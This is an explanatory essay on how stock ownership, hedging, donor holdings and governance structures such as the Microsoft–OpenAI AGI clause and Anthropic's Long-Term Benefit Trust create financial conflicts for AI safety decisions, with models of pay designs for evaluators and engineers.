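Marti Subrahmanyam, Dragon Yongjun Tang and Sarah Qian Wang tested the theory in *Does the Tail Wag the Dog?* (2014). They compared 901 North American companies on which credit default swaps began trading between 1997 and 2009 with companies that had no such swaps. Once trading began, a company's estimated chance of bankruptcy more than doubled, though from a very low level.

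Swaps and bankruptcy may be linked because dealers start selling swaps on companies that they expect to get into trouble. To test for this, the researchers used differences in how much each company's banks hedged their foreign currency risk. Banks that hedge one risk tend to hedge others, but their currency hedges should have little to do with any one borrower's health. The researchers still found an increase in bankruptcy. The increase was larger for companies whose swaps mostly paid nothing after a voluntary restructuring, as the example above would predict.

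This is good evidence that the swaps made bankruptcy more likely, but weaker evidence that overinsured lenders caused the increase. The researchers observed trading in the swaps but not each lender's net exposure. They also found that companies had more lenders after trading began, and a larger group of lenders finds it harder to agree on a rescue whether or not any of them are hedged.

### Hedges on AI labs

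Broadcom has the most complicated known position in an AI lab. It supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock in November. It has also agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes instead of cash rent for the equipment. Rijo reports that notes issued in normal conditions carry 9% interest, while those issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period" carry 13%.

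The higher rate is worth an extra $40 million in the first year on $1 billion of notes. Broadcom could therefore earn more from trouble that Anthropic survives. But if the trouble brought even a 4% chance that Anthropic would repay nothing, the average loss would exceed the extra interest. If Anthropic collapsed, Broadcom would also lose its rent and the value of its shares, so it would gain only if it had a hedge that paid more than its combined losses on the notes, rent and shares.

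Anyone can now hedge or bet against Anthropic. Dina reports that traders were using perpetual futures on its stock before the listing. These contracts track a price and never expire, and the seller gains if the price falls. Since the listing, traders have also been able to short the shares. A supplier with $1 billion of Anthropic stock and a $1.5 billion short position would make a net profit of $50 million if the share price fell 10%.

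A supplier that profits if an AI lab loses value could not use its shares to vote for a harmful decision, but it might deliver chips late or refuse to relax the terms of a loan. An empty creditor of an AI lab is therefore more likely to be a supplier or a cloud company than an ordinary shareholder. The best protection is probably that most suppliers would lose far more in future sales than they could make by shorting the lab. No investor or lender appears to have disclosed a hedge larger than its stake in Anthropic or OpenAI.

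### Microsoft and the AGI clause

For several years, Microsoft had a contract that would have cost it money if OpenAI had succeeded in building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". When the two companies became partners in 2019, OpenAI planned to license only its "pre-AGI technologies". Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology once OpenAI reached AGI. Willison (2026) traces the clause's revisions in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

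| Date | What AGI would change | Test for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Microsoft's license would not cover it | The charter's general definition |
| 2023, reported in December 2024 | Microsoft would lose commercial rights | Systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit for early investors |
| October 2025 | Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue would end, as would its access to research methods if AGI came before 2030 | OpenAI declares AGI and an independent expert panel confirms it |
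| February 2026 | No change | No change |
| April 2026 | Nothing | None needed |

The clause was expensive for Microsoft because OpenAI pays it a share of revenue, which *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts at 20%. Suppose OpenAI had revenue of $50 billion a year and the panel confirmed AGI with four years of payments left. Microsoft would lose $40 billion in payments. OpenAI would keep that money, and Microsoft would recover $10.8 billion of it through its 27% stake, for a net loss of $29.2 billion.

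Microsoft would still gain overall if AGI added more than about $108 billion to the rest of OpenAI's value, which is only 13% of $852 billion. It therefore had little reason to want OpenAI's research to fail. Its best outcome was for OpenAI to build AGI without anyone confirming it. OpenAI's other shareholders, by contrast, stood to benefit from an early declaration, which would have saved them $29.2 billion.

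An argument over a label can matter for safety because AI companies often promise stricter precautions once a model reaches a certain level of capability. To keep that promise, a company has to recognize when a model has reached that level. If a partner will lose billions of dollars when the company admits this, the partner has a reason to argue that the model hasn't reached it yet.

The 2023 test reduced the conflict by setting the threshold at the most that OpenAI's earliest investors could receive under their profit caps. Microsoft would have kept its rights until OpenAI could pay those investors that amount. But profit is a poor guide to what a model can do, and a dangerous model might earn very little. The expert panel was a better answer because it took the final decision away from the two companies with money at stake.

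The April 2026 agreement stopped tying money to whether OpenAI has reached AGI. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft also keeps a license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) both conclude that the AGI clause is gone.

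The new terms may instead make Microsoft less patient. If a safety delay moves $10 billion of OpenAI's sales from 2030 to 2031, Microsoft loses $2 billion, unless OpenAI's payments to it have already reached their limit. Microsoft's other business with OpenAI also brought in $10 billion of revenue in the quarter that ended on September 30, 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026).

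## Safety funders who own AI stock

Charities pay for some of the research, outside testing and lobbying meant to make AI safer, and a growing share of their money comes from people who own AI stock. Some donors hold this stock on purpose, because a charity with shares in the companies it worries about has more money when those companies are growing fast, which may be when it has the most work to do. But the charity loses money if it succeeds in slowing them down.

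### Mission hedging

*Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (Roth Tran, 2017) named this strategy "mission hedging" and gave the first formal model of it. Foundations that object to a company usually either sell its shares or let their money managers seek the best return regardless. Roth Tran argues that both approaches overlook a link between the company's profits and the foundation's need for money. For example, a foundation that fights lung cancer might hold more tobacco stock than an ordinary investor would. If smoking increases, the stock rises and the foundation can afford more campaigns. The foundation loses money if the tobacco company goes out of business, but by then it no longer needs that money.

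Let v be the good that an extra dollar does, which depends on how bad the problem has become. Moving a little money from investment B to investment A helps the foundation when

Cov(v, r_A − r_B) + E[v] × E[r_A − r_B] > 0,

where r_A and r_B are the two returns and E means an average. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. The hedge therefore works if A does better than B when money is most useful, and if A's average return isn't too much lower.

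Roth Tran gives two reasons why a dollar might do more good as a problem grows. First, each additional bit of damage may be worse than the last, as when a species loses its final piece of habitat. Second, a program may solve a fixed fraction of the problem. An advertising campaign that persuades one smoker in fifty to quit, for example, helps more people when more people smoke.

Suppose a safety charity has $100 million to invest for a year, and fast and slow AI progress are equally likely.

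| AI progress | Value of an index fund | Value of AI stock | Good done per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | $110 million | $160 million | 3 |
| Slow | $110 million | $50 million | 1 |

On average, AI stock leaves the charity with less money than the index fund ($105 million against $110 million) but does more good (265 units against 220), because most of the money arrives under fast progress, when each dollar does three times as much good. The hedge is worthwhile here if a dollar does at least 1.2 times as much good under fast progress as it does otherwise. If fast progress left so little time that a dollar did only half as much good, the charity would do better with the index fund.

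Hauke Hillebrandt extended the idea to other causes, including global poverty, factory farming and AI, and even to career choice. He added that the hedge can backfire if the purchase helps the company. Someone who buys listed shares from another investor gives the company no money, and others would probably have bought the shares anyway. An early investor may give a startup money it could not have raised elsewhere. By this test, a safety donor who bought Anthropic stock on the Nasdaq did little harm, but one who invested in its early rounds may have sped up the work they were hedging against.

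Roth Tran called mission hedging "a specific strategy for specific foundations" in the American Economic Association's *Mission insurance* (2019). Her model includes lost donations, managers' distaste for the investment and any help the investment gives the company.

### Dickens's estimates for AI

Michael Dickens, who writes about how donors should invest, built a model to work out how much hedging is enough. He assumes that a dollar's value rises in proportion to the problem and that the hedge itself earns nothing on average. The best share of the charity's wealth to put in the hedge is then

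h = ρσ_b/(γσ_h),

where ρ is the correlation between the hedge and the problem, σ_b and σ_h are their volatilities (how much each typically varies from year to year), and γ measures the charity's aversion to risk. With ρ = 0.3, σ_h = 18% and γ = 2, the share is about 3% if the problem's volatility is 4% and 17% if it is 20%.

In 2022 Dickens applied the model to AI. He estimated the volatility of AI progress at 18% to 20% based on revenue across American industries, about 15% based on scores on machine-learning benchmarks, and 4% to 9% based on forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive. He also looked for investments that tracked progress. An industry's stock returns had an average correlation of only about 0.2 with its revenue. A semiconductor index tracked the growth of AI models somewhat better on one measure, at 0.5, but so did the American stock market as a whole. Dickens concluded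 that a simple basket of AI stocks would have a correlation of at most 0.3 with AI progress, and that even a carefully designed one would probably not exceed 0.5.

Dickens then asked where a donor should put the next dollar if half of their wealth was in an old holding, such as a founder's stock, and half was in a well-diversified portfolio. Adding to the diversified portfolio usually did better than buying the hedge, because a donor can borrow to invest more in a less volatile portfolio. In Dickens's figures, the global market returns 5% a year with 9% volatility, AI stock returns 7% with 25% volatility, and borrowing costs 2%. If the donor borrows until each investment has 30% volatility, the market portfolio returns about 12% and the AI stock about 8%. The hedge has to make up that gap by paying out when money is more useful.

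| Volatility of AI progress | Correlation at which the hedge beats the global market |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 |
| 15% | 0.3 |
| 10% | 0.5 |
| Below 10% | None that is plausible |

In every case, the mission hedge did worse than a portfolio of stocks chosen for higher expected returns. Dickens estimated a 70% chance that safety donors should not add to a mission hedge.

Several of his inputs now look dated. The benchmark scores he used end in 2021 or earlier, and he noted that AI was then a small part of the business of companies like Google. Since November 2026, donors have been able to buy shares in Anthropic, whose business is almost entirely AI. Anthropic's share price should follow AI progress more closely than a semiconductor index did, but it also depends on competition. If OpenAI pulled ahead, AI progress might speed up while Anthropic's stock fell.

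The forecasts are probably the most outdated part of Dickens's analysis. Dickens turned each one into a rate of progress by dividing one by the number of years remaining. Bringing the date forward by a year raises the rate from 4.5% to 4.8% when 22 years remain, as forecasters typically expected in 2022, but from 20% to 25% when five years remain. Forecasts have become much shorter since then, so this measure would now be more volatile, which favors the hedge. But AI companies also make up more of the stock market than they did, so a donor with an ordinary index fund already owns some of the hedge.

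The result also depends on whether donors can borrow and whether AI stocks will beat the market. Donors who can't borrow may do better with AI stock, because it has the higher return before borrowing. Under assumptions otherwise unfavorable to the hedge, beating the stock market by one percentage point a year would be enough to make AI stock better than the global portfolio. But a donor who buys for that reason is making an ordinary investment, and would have the same reason to buy however they planned to spend the money.

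The model's weakest assumption is that money becomes more useful as AI advances. Dickens also tried a version in which a donor's wealth grows until human-level AI arrives and then becomes useless. In that version, faster progress leaves less time for the money to grow, and he found no reasonable inputs that made the hedge worthwhile.

Many Anthropic employees who plan to donate hold almost all their wealth in the company's stock. The model doesn't justify this even with favorable inputs, which support a hedge of only 17% on top of an index fund. Those donors need to believe the stock will do unusually well, or have some other reason not to sell it.

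### When success lowers the endowment

The basic model of mission hedging takes AI progress as given. It assumes that a charity responds to that progress, but that the charity's investments do not affect how hard it tries to change it. Roth Tran points out in a footnote that a foundation's staff may put less effort into opposing a company if the endowment that pays them depends heavily on that company's stock.

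Suppose a foundation with $10 billion, half of it in AI stock, is considering a $20 million campaign for a law that would require safety tests before every major release. The campaign would raise the chance of the law passing by five percentage points, and the law would lower AI stock prices by 10%. The foundation would lose $500 million if the law passed, so the campaign would cost it an average of $25 million in stock losses, on top of the $20 million it would spend directly.

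A donor with $100,000 of AI stock who gives $1,000 to the same campaign, with the same effect per dollar, loses an average of two and a half cents in stock value and can safely ignore the conflict. The foundation loses an average of $1,250 in stock value for every $1,000 it gives.

A foundation that cared only about AI safety could partly discount that loss, because it would lose the money only if the law passed, and it would presumably need less money then. The choice is harder for a foundation that also funds other causes, such as malaria. A fall in AI stock would leave it less to spend on malaria, and the law would not reduce the need for that spending. Its staff could therefore oppose the campaign solely to protect their other charitable work.

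A funder could avoid this conflict by betting against AI companies instead. It would then profit from a successful campaign, but it would have the least money when AI was advancing fastest. It would also gain from exaggerating the danger. Roth Tran notes that such a bet makes money only if investors don't already expect the campaign to succeed.

The same pressure can affect groups the foundation funds. A group that tests AI models might publish a report that delays a release and lowers the developer's share price. If its main funder's wealth is in that developer's stock, the group's next grant may be smaller even if nobody at the foundation objects to the report.

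### The case for selling

In a 2024 online debate among donors, one participant urged safety donors to sell their AI stock, comparing them to climate donors who invest in oil. He thought people with large gains would find reasons to expect AI to arrive later, or to dismiss a pause in development as impossible, so they could wait for the price to rise further.

Others suggested holding the stock in a charitable fund, where the donor cannot profit personally. The critic replied that most donors would still like to be able to give away a billion dollars. This is consistent with the example of the foundation, which stood to lose $25 million even though no personal profit was at stake.

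The best argument for keeping the stock is that selling it could mean missing large gains in the future where safety money might matter most. If AI companies grew from 5% of the stock market to 50%, their shares would do about ten times as well as the market, so a donor who had sold them and bought an index fund would miss about 90% of the possible gain. The donor who made this argument was still unsure that keeping the stock was right, and worried that it could bias safety advocates and make them less credible.

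The argument doesn't show how likely that growth is, and investors who expect it have already pushed up the stock price. It also depends on donors being free to spend the money well, but a donor who has spent years hoping that a lab's stock will rise may not be the best judge of when to start funding efforts to regulate that lab.

Selling AI stock is unlikely to hurt AI companies much. Roth Tran cites a model in which environmental investors' refusal to hold a polluting company's stock makes it invest in cleaner technology only if those investors account for at least 20% of the investment in the company. She judged most foundations too small to make a difference. Studies disagree about whether the boycott of companies in apartheid South Africa lowered share prices.

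Anthropic may be an exception. According to figures reported by Canelakes, the company and its staff have committed roughly $136 billion to charity at the listing price, in addition to the founders' pledges of $112 billion. Together these commitments come to about 17% of the company. If all these donors sold their shares for ethical reasons, they could conceivably affect the company's conduct, but few people who built their fortunes there seem likely to want that.

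### Where safety money came from in 2026

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is probably the largest established funder of AI safety. According to Pollard, it has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to AI safety and other causes, including global health and animal welfare. Most of that money came from the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. A spokesperson said the couple moved their stake to a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally. They have not named the nonprofit. Outsiders cannot judge whether the stake affects Coefficient's grants without knowing who controls the nonprofit, how much stock it holds and whether it funds safety work.

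Much larger sums may follow the Anthropic and OpenAI listings. Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, estimated that the listings would create $370 billion in new charitable assets, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Ransohoff expected at least $37 billion a year in donations from AI wealth. According to The Next Web, annual donations could approach $100 billion if company valuations doubled and donors gave faster. It also warns that a fall in AI stock would cut the budget for auditing AI just as the case for audits grew stronger.

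Semafor expects Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation to be the two main channels for this money. The OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI makes up most of its assets, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, has rejected the idea that Coefficient is Anthropic's foundation. But if much of its future money comes from Anthropic's shareholders, its grantees will be examining the company that made their donors rich.

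The value of the new money already changes with the market. Between November 19 and 23, the commitments from Anthropic's charitable fund, its staff's pledges and the company's matching gifts fell in value from $156 billion to $144 billion, a drop of about $12 billion, which is more than Coefficient has directed in its history. Only part of the pledged money will go to AI safety, and nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much.

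Little is publicly known about how donors will handle the conflict. Anthropic has promised to publish more about its fund's governance in the coming months but has not said when the fund will start giving money away. The founders have not decided who will receive their donations or when.

The 2022 collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX gave charities a reason to worry about relying on one source of funding, because recipients of grants from its charitable arm faced demands to return the money. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports one donor's view that charities would not face such demands over gifts from Anthropic staff, even if the whole AI industry collapsed, because the staff earned their stock legitimately. In such a collapse, charities could probably keep what they had received but would still lose the donations they were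 expecting.

AI wealth sometimes funds campaigns for regulation. In 2026, Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a group that supports rules on AI transparency and on the risk of biological and cyber attacks. Anthropic says that good governance means more scrutiny of companies like itself. The gift is evidence that holders of AI stock will sometimes back rules that could lower its price. But the group also supports limits on chip exports, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese rivals. A better test would be a large gift to a campaign for something that clearly threatened the company's value, such as a long pause in training new models.

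### When an accident lowers the stock

Mission hedging relies on AI stock rising as the danger grows. *Does EA's funding base have the wrong correlation structure?* argues that if AI goes badly, AI stocks may instead collapse just when charities need money most. (EA is effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good.) The post also gives the counterargument that AI stocks would most likely fall because AI had turned out to matter less than people expected, which would also reduce the need for safety work.

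Both kinds of fall are possible, and even a small chance of the worse one can outweigh the benefit of the hedge. Suppose the charity with $100 million now faces a 40% chance of fast progress, a 50% chance of slow progress and a 10% chance of a serious accident that the world survives. After the accident, its AI stock would be worth $20 million and each $1 million would do 6 units of good. If the index fund were still worth $110 million in every case, the charity would do 253 units of good on average by holding the fund and only 229 by holding AI stock.

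### Catastrophes that leave no one to collect

If the accident killed everyone, money would do no good afterward, whatever the charity had invested in, so the 10% chance would no longer affect the comparison. AI stock would do 217 units of good on average and the index fund 187, so the hedge would look worthwhile again. The stock could help only by providing money before the catastrophe, when there may still be time to prevent it.

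AI stock can't benefit its owner after AI kills everyone, and neither can any other financial position. A contract that paid $1 million in that event would be worthless to its buyer, and its seller would never have to pay. It would trade near zero however likely the event was, so its price would be useless as a forecast. Someone who expects extinction can profit only by getting the money beforehand. For example, a sceptic might pay them $100 now in return for $200 in ten years if people are still alive. This is a loan at about 7% interest, and the sceptic has to trust the borrower to save enough to repay it.

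This also weakens the case for paying safety evaluators in stock, which assumes an accident would ruin the company but leave cash with its value. A catastrophe that killed everyone would make cash worthless too. Suppose an evaluator has $5 million and sees a 20% chance of such a catastrophe, which a delay would prevent. If the money is in cash, a warning that leads to the delay saves $1 million on average. If it is in company stock that would fall 10% because of the delay, the warning saves only $500,000. The evaluator's own life is a far stronger reason to speak up in either case, but holding stock instead of cash weakens the financial reason.

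## Rules and pay designs that limit the problem

In the United States, the directors and top officers of a listed company may not hold positions in its stock that make them richer overall when the price falls. The rule prevents this dangerous incentive but doesn't address a more common one, which is that people who own stock stand to lose money if the company delays for safety. Remedies for that depend mostly on how companies choose to pay their staff and who makes the final decisions.

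### Betting against one's own company

Under Section 16(c) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, a listed company's directors, officers and owners of more than 10% of a class of its voting stock may not sell shares in the company that they don't own. A related rule lets them hold options and similar contracts that gain when the share price falls, but only on as many shares as they own.

This works much like the limit in the 1774 Act. A director with a million shares may buy protection on all of them and be left with no financial stake in whether the company fails, but may not buy protection on 1.5 million and profit from a collapse. Lorne Weil's swap on 500,000 Autotote shares would pass this test if he owned at least that many.

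The subtitle of David Schizer's *Executives and hedging* refers to the "fragile legal foundation" of incentive pay, and section 16(c) does leave large gaps. It does not cover ordinary engineers or safety evaluators. It probably does not cover Amazon and Google either, because although each owns more than a tenth of Anthropic, their shares carry no votes. It also applies only to positions in the company's stock, so it does not stop a director from buying event contracts that pay if the company breaks a safety promise.

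Tax law discourages everyone else from hedging fully. Since 1997, a US taxpayer who hedges away nearly all the risk of a share that has risen in value has generally owed tax as if they had sold it. An evaluator who did this with $5 million of stock that cost almost nothing would owe about $1.2 million at the top federal rate of 23.8%. A collar that leaves the owner with some risk usually avoids the tax, which may help explain why collars were so common among the hedges that researchers found.

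### Company policies and the European rule

The rule implementing Section 955 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires a listed company to describe any policy it has on whether employees and directors may hedge its stock, and to identify the people the policy covers. A company without a policy must disclose that fact or state that it generally allows hedging. The rule does not require companies to ban hedging or anyone to disclose actual hedges. A company could therefore comply by disclosing a policy that forbids its ten top officers to hedge but allows everyone who tests its models to do so.

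The disclosure goes in the proxy statement that a company sends to shareholders before they elect directors. Anthropic's first is probably due in 2027. Until then, it is unclear whether Anthropic lets its staff hedge, since press reports on its listing cover the lock-up at length but hardly mention hedging. Lock-up agreements usually forbid hedging the locked shares as well as selling them. Anthropic's lock-up and similar agreements cover about 15.5 billion shares, according to MarketWatch, including those that holders could get from options and convertible notes. If the agreements contain the usual terms, they ban hedging much more broadly than section 16(c) does, but only until the lock-up expires.

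The European Union goes further for banks. Its Capital Requirements Directive requires banks to defer at least 40% of the variable pay of staff who take significant risks, usually for four or five years, and to reduce or recover the pay if things go badly. These staff must promise not to offset this with personal hedges or with insurance on their pay or liability. Under the European Banking Authority's guidelines, banks should check compliance by inspecting the accounts that staff hold with them and requiring staff to report accounts held elsewhere. This resembles the random inspections in Bisin and colleagues' model, but an employee can still hedge through a friend's account or an unreported one.

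The table shows which rules apply to an AI company that has listed and to one that has not.

| Rule | Anthropic | OpenAI, while private |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on net short positions (section 16(c)) | Directors, officers and large holders of voting stock | Nobody |
| Disclosure of hedging policy (section 955) | The company | Nobody |
| Tax on near-complete hedges | US taxpayers | US taxpayers |
| Ban on trading on inside information | Everyone | Everyone |
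| EU rule on bankers' hedges | Nobody | Nobody |

A private lab can still ban hedging in its contracts with staff. The European rule works because it stops bankers from hedging pay that falls when their risks turn out badly. If an AI lab paid its evaluators in ordinary stock, the same rule would also stop them from hedging against the money they would lose if their own warning lowered the share price.

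### Preset sale plans

Staff at a listed company often know things that would move its share price, so selling stock exposes them to accusations of insider trading. Rule 10b5-1 gives them a defence if they sell under a written plan adopted when they had no important private information. The plan fixes the amounts, prices and dates of future sales, or a formula for them, and a broker then makes the sales whatever the employee learns later. Directors and officers must wait at least 90 days after adopting a plan before the first sale, and other employees must wait 30 days. An employee who hedges the shares during the plan loses the defence.

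In late July 2026, The Information reported that Anthropic was considering requiring such plans for all its staff. Reuters noted that companies typically use them only for top executives and certain finance and legal staff. According to 董静's *Anthropic考虑IPO后要求所有员工按固定计划卖股，打破行业惯例*, the law firm Gibson Dunn found that only 13% of S&P 100 companies required or encouraged directors and executives to trade solely through such plans.

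Anthropic does not appear to have announced a decision. It let staff sell shares on the first day of trading, which is consistent with either outcome because employees could have adopted plans before the listing.

A preset selling plan reduces the cost of a safety warning most for staff who are in a hurry to sell. Suppose a warning would lower the share price by 10% for three months, after which it would recover. An evaluator who was about to sell $5 million of stock would lose $500,000. With a plan that spread the sales evenly over a year, only three of the twelve monthly instalments would fall in that period, and the loss would be $125,000. But an evaluator who could choose when to sell might wait for the price to recover and lose nothing, so a plan could make a warning more costly for them.

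Employees can also game the plans. An employee who suspects that a test will go badly in two months can adopt a plan today and sell before the result comes out, and it would be hard to prove that the suspicion counted as important information. Employees can also cancel a plan when they learn that good news is coming, because deciding not to sell is not a trade. Frequent cancellations make the defence harder to use, but a single cancellation may attract little notice.

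The best safety argument for compulsory plans is that when everyone's sales are already fixed, more staff can safely see test results, and some of them may object to a release. A listed company that lets employees choose when to trade has a reason to hide bad results from most of them, since anyone who knew would have to stop trading. 董静 reports that Anthropic wants to keep information flowing freely among its staff after the listing. The drawback of compulsory plans is that staff lose the freedom to sell when they need the money or think the price is high.

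### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

A company can give important decisions to people who own none of its stock instead of changing what its staff own. The leading example is Anthropic's trust, which has five seats, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Four were filled when the company filed to go public in October 2026. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the trustees as the global health executive Neil Shah, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Owning no stock does not help a trustee judge a difficult test result, and Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

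The trust's main power is to elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, points out that it has no authority over strategy or daily management. Shortly before the listing, the pseudonymous author loops (2026) noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that Anthropic also had to warn the trust before taking certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Trustees who thought a new model was unsafe therefore could not stop its release themselves and would have to persuade the directors they had chosen, or replace them.

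The directors may not get to decide either. The law scholar Kevin Frazier said he did not think he had seen any explicit requirement to defer to the board on such questions (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*). The directors are also allowed to have a financial interest. Directors other than the founders were among the people who could sell stock on the first day of trading, so the trustees' independence does not necessarily extend to the people they appoint.

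The seven founders use a single special share to elect the other three directors. The share also carries their 50.1% of the general vote. If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, its votes are divided in the same proportions as those of public shareholders. The share ceases to exist once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

The trust also has less control over one of its four seats than over the others. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that if the trust appoints someone to that seat, or removes the holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and send it to a vote of employees. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of its founders, sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally requires such committees to be independent but exempts companies controlled by another body,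 as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains.

The trust can therefore choose three directors freely and the founders can choose three, while employees may decide who holds the deciding vote. This appears to be how the founders and employees could together overrule the trust. Staff whose stock would lose value if a profitable but dangerous model were delayed could thus decide a dispute over it.

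The trust did not have a working majority on the board just before the listing, because one of its four seats had been empty since May and, according to loops, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. The trust was partly responsible for this weakness, since it could have filled the seat.

Critics had questioned the trust's power well before then. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) described a supermajority of stockholders as a safeguard against the trustees, with the required majority growing over time. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule or even abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything they disliked. In October 2026, loops found no such override in the company's charter and presumed it was in the trust's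 agreement, which was not public.

Trustees whom others can overrule may still be better than trustees who own stock. Suppose a trustee with no stock values keeping a safety commitment at $200,000 and c is $400,000, which gives an effort of 0.5. If others would overrule the trustee four times in ten, the expected benefit of effort drops by 40% and effort falls to 0.3. A trustee who faced the same odds but would lose $500,000 in stock value by enforcing the commitment would make no effort. Overruling the trust also takes some work. A vote of more than 5,000 employees on removing a director would be unlikely to stay secret, and the founders would have to explain why they wanted it.

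Trustees can do little about decisions they never hear of, such as an evaluator's choice to rerun a failed test. A trust also depends heavily on who its trustees are. Frazier called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" and noted that the founders had helped choose the first trustees.

Stokel-Walker reports that OpenAI's agreement with California lets its Safety and Security Committee halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The chief executive or a delegate normally decides whether to release a model, so the committee has to step in to stop a release. In September 2026 Paul Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, where the committee sits, and he attends the company's board as a non-voting observer. The tax scholar Ellen Aprill thinks the agreement protects the public better than earlier proposals,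 but worries that directors who serve on both boards will find it hard not to be "dazzled by the potential for profits". A veto like this is probably more useful for stopping a single dangerous release than the power to replace directors, provided the committee is willing to use it.

### Outside evaluators

Governments have stricter rules for their own staff. A US criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. § 208, bars federal employees from working on a matter that would directly and predictably affect their own financial interests or those of a spouse or minor child. This covers evaluators at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models. The government exempts small holdings in listed companies, with a limit that has long been $15,000 for matters involving a particular company. The exemption doesn't cover shares in private companies, so before Anthropic's listing even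 a small holding could have disqualified someone from testing its models.

The statute also covers the interests of any organisation with which an employee is negotiating for a job. This matters in AI, where an evaluator may hope to work for the company whose model they are testing. The statute does not cover an evaluator who evaluates a company leniently and starts negotiating for a job there six months later.

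Such rules can shut out the people who know a lab best, because former employees often still own its stock. US law makes selling less expensive by letting federal employees who must sell defer capital gains tax if they reinvest in government bonds or diversified funds. Former lab staff may still be unable to sell during a lock-up. Britain's AI Security Institute employs civil servants, who must declare any shareholdings they could benefit from through their official position. Their department can then tell them to sell. This is more flexible than the American statute but relies more on managers' judgement.

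Private evaluators set their own rules. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has said that it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they have given it free access to models and computing credits. This policy keeps METR's income from depending on the companies it evaluates, but it is less clear what stock its staff may own. A lab that hires an outside evaluator could require that nobody on the project have a financial stake in the lab or its rivals. Disclosure alone would be a weaker remedy, because advisers in the experiment exaggerated more after revealing how they were paid.

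### Alternative pay designs

The effort model gives a rough way to compare pay designs. Suppose an engineer would earn a $200,000 bonus for keeping a safety commitment but holds stock that will be worth $100,000 more if the commitment fails. With c = $400,000, effort is 0.25. The table shows the effect of several changes to this design, and how much of each effect would remain if the change were gamed in one plausible way.

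| Design | Effort | How the engineer games it | Effort after gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash instead of stock | 0.5 | Buys the same stock with the cash | 0.25 |
| $200,000 of pay deferred and lost if a breach comes to light, as half do | 0.5 | Hides the breach, so only one in ten comes to light | 0.3 |
| Extra $200,000 bonus for a good safety score | 0.5 | Repeats tests until the score is good | 0.3 |
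| $400,000 deposit, lost if a breach comes to light, as half do | 0.75 | Bets on the breach to recover the whole deposit | 0.25 |

#### Cash

Now that Anthropic stock trades on the Nasdaq, evaluators paid in cash can more easily undo the policy by buying shares themselves. The policy would need to ban evaluators from buying their employer's shares and, ideally, set a timetable for selling the shares they already own.

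#### Deferral and clawback

Deferred pay suits AI safety because problems may take years to appear. Withholding money is also easier than recovering it once an employee has spent it, paid tax on it or left the country. But employees value late payments less. An engineer who discounts future pay at 10% a year would want a promise of about $293,000 in four years to replace $200,000 today.

A rule that takes pay back after a breach can also discourage people from reporting mistakes. An engineer who discovers their own mistake a year after a release would lose $200,000 by reporting it. The company could let people who report their own mistakes keep the money. A careless engineer might then skip a test and confess only when someone else was about to find out, so the exemption would need to cover only early reports.

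US law requires listed companies, including Anthropic, to claw back some executive bonuses. If a company corrects its accounts, it must recover bonuses that executives earned over the previous three years based on the wrong figures. The rule covers only executive officers and financial results, so a broken safety promise does not trigger it. The company may not pay for insurance against the loss, but executives may buy it themselves, which the European rule for banks would forbid.

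#### Safety bonuses

A bonus needs a safety measure that distinguishes kept commitments from broken ones. In the table's example, an engineer who keeps the commitment gets a good score 90% of the time, and one who breaks it gets a good score 40% of the time. Keeping the commitment raises the chance of the $200,000 bonus by 50 percentage points, which is worth $100,000. If the engineer can rerun tests until 80% of broken commitments also get a good score, the difference shrinks to ten percentage points, worth $20,000. The company's average payment rises from $130,000 to $166,000, even though it gets less effort in return.

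Large companies use such bonuses. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress in 2024 that cybersecurity would determine a third of the individual performance part of senior executives' bonuses. A board's judgement is harder to game than a test score, but a board whose members own stock may be reluctant to say the year went badly. A lab could instead pay evaluators for each serious flaw they find, once outsiders confirm it. That would reward warnings, but evaluators might pursue flaws that are easy to prove and neglect more dangerous ones.

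#### Stock that pays only after a safe outcome

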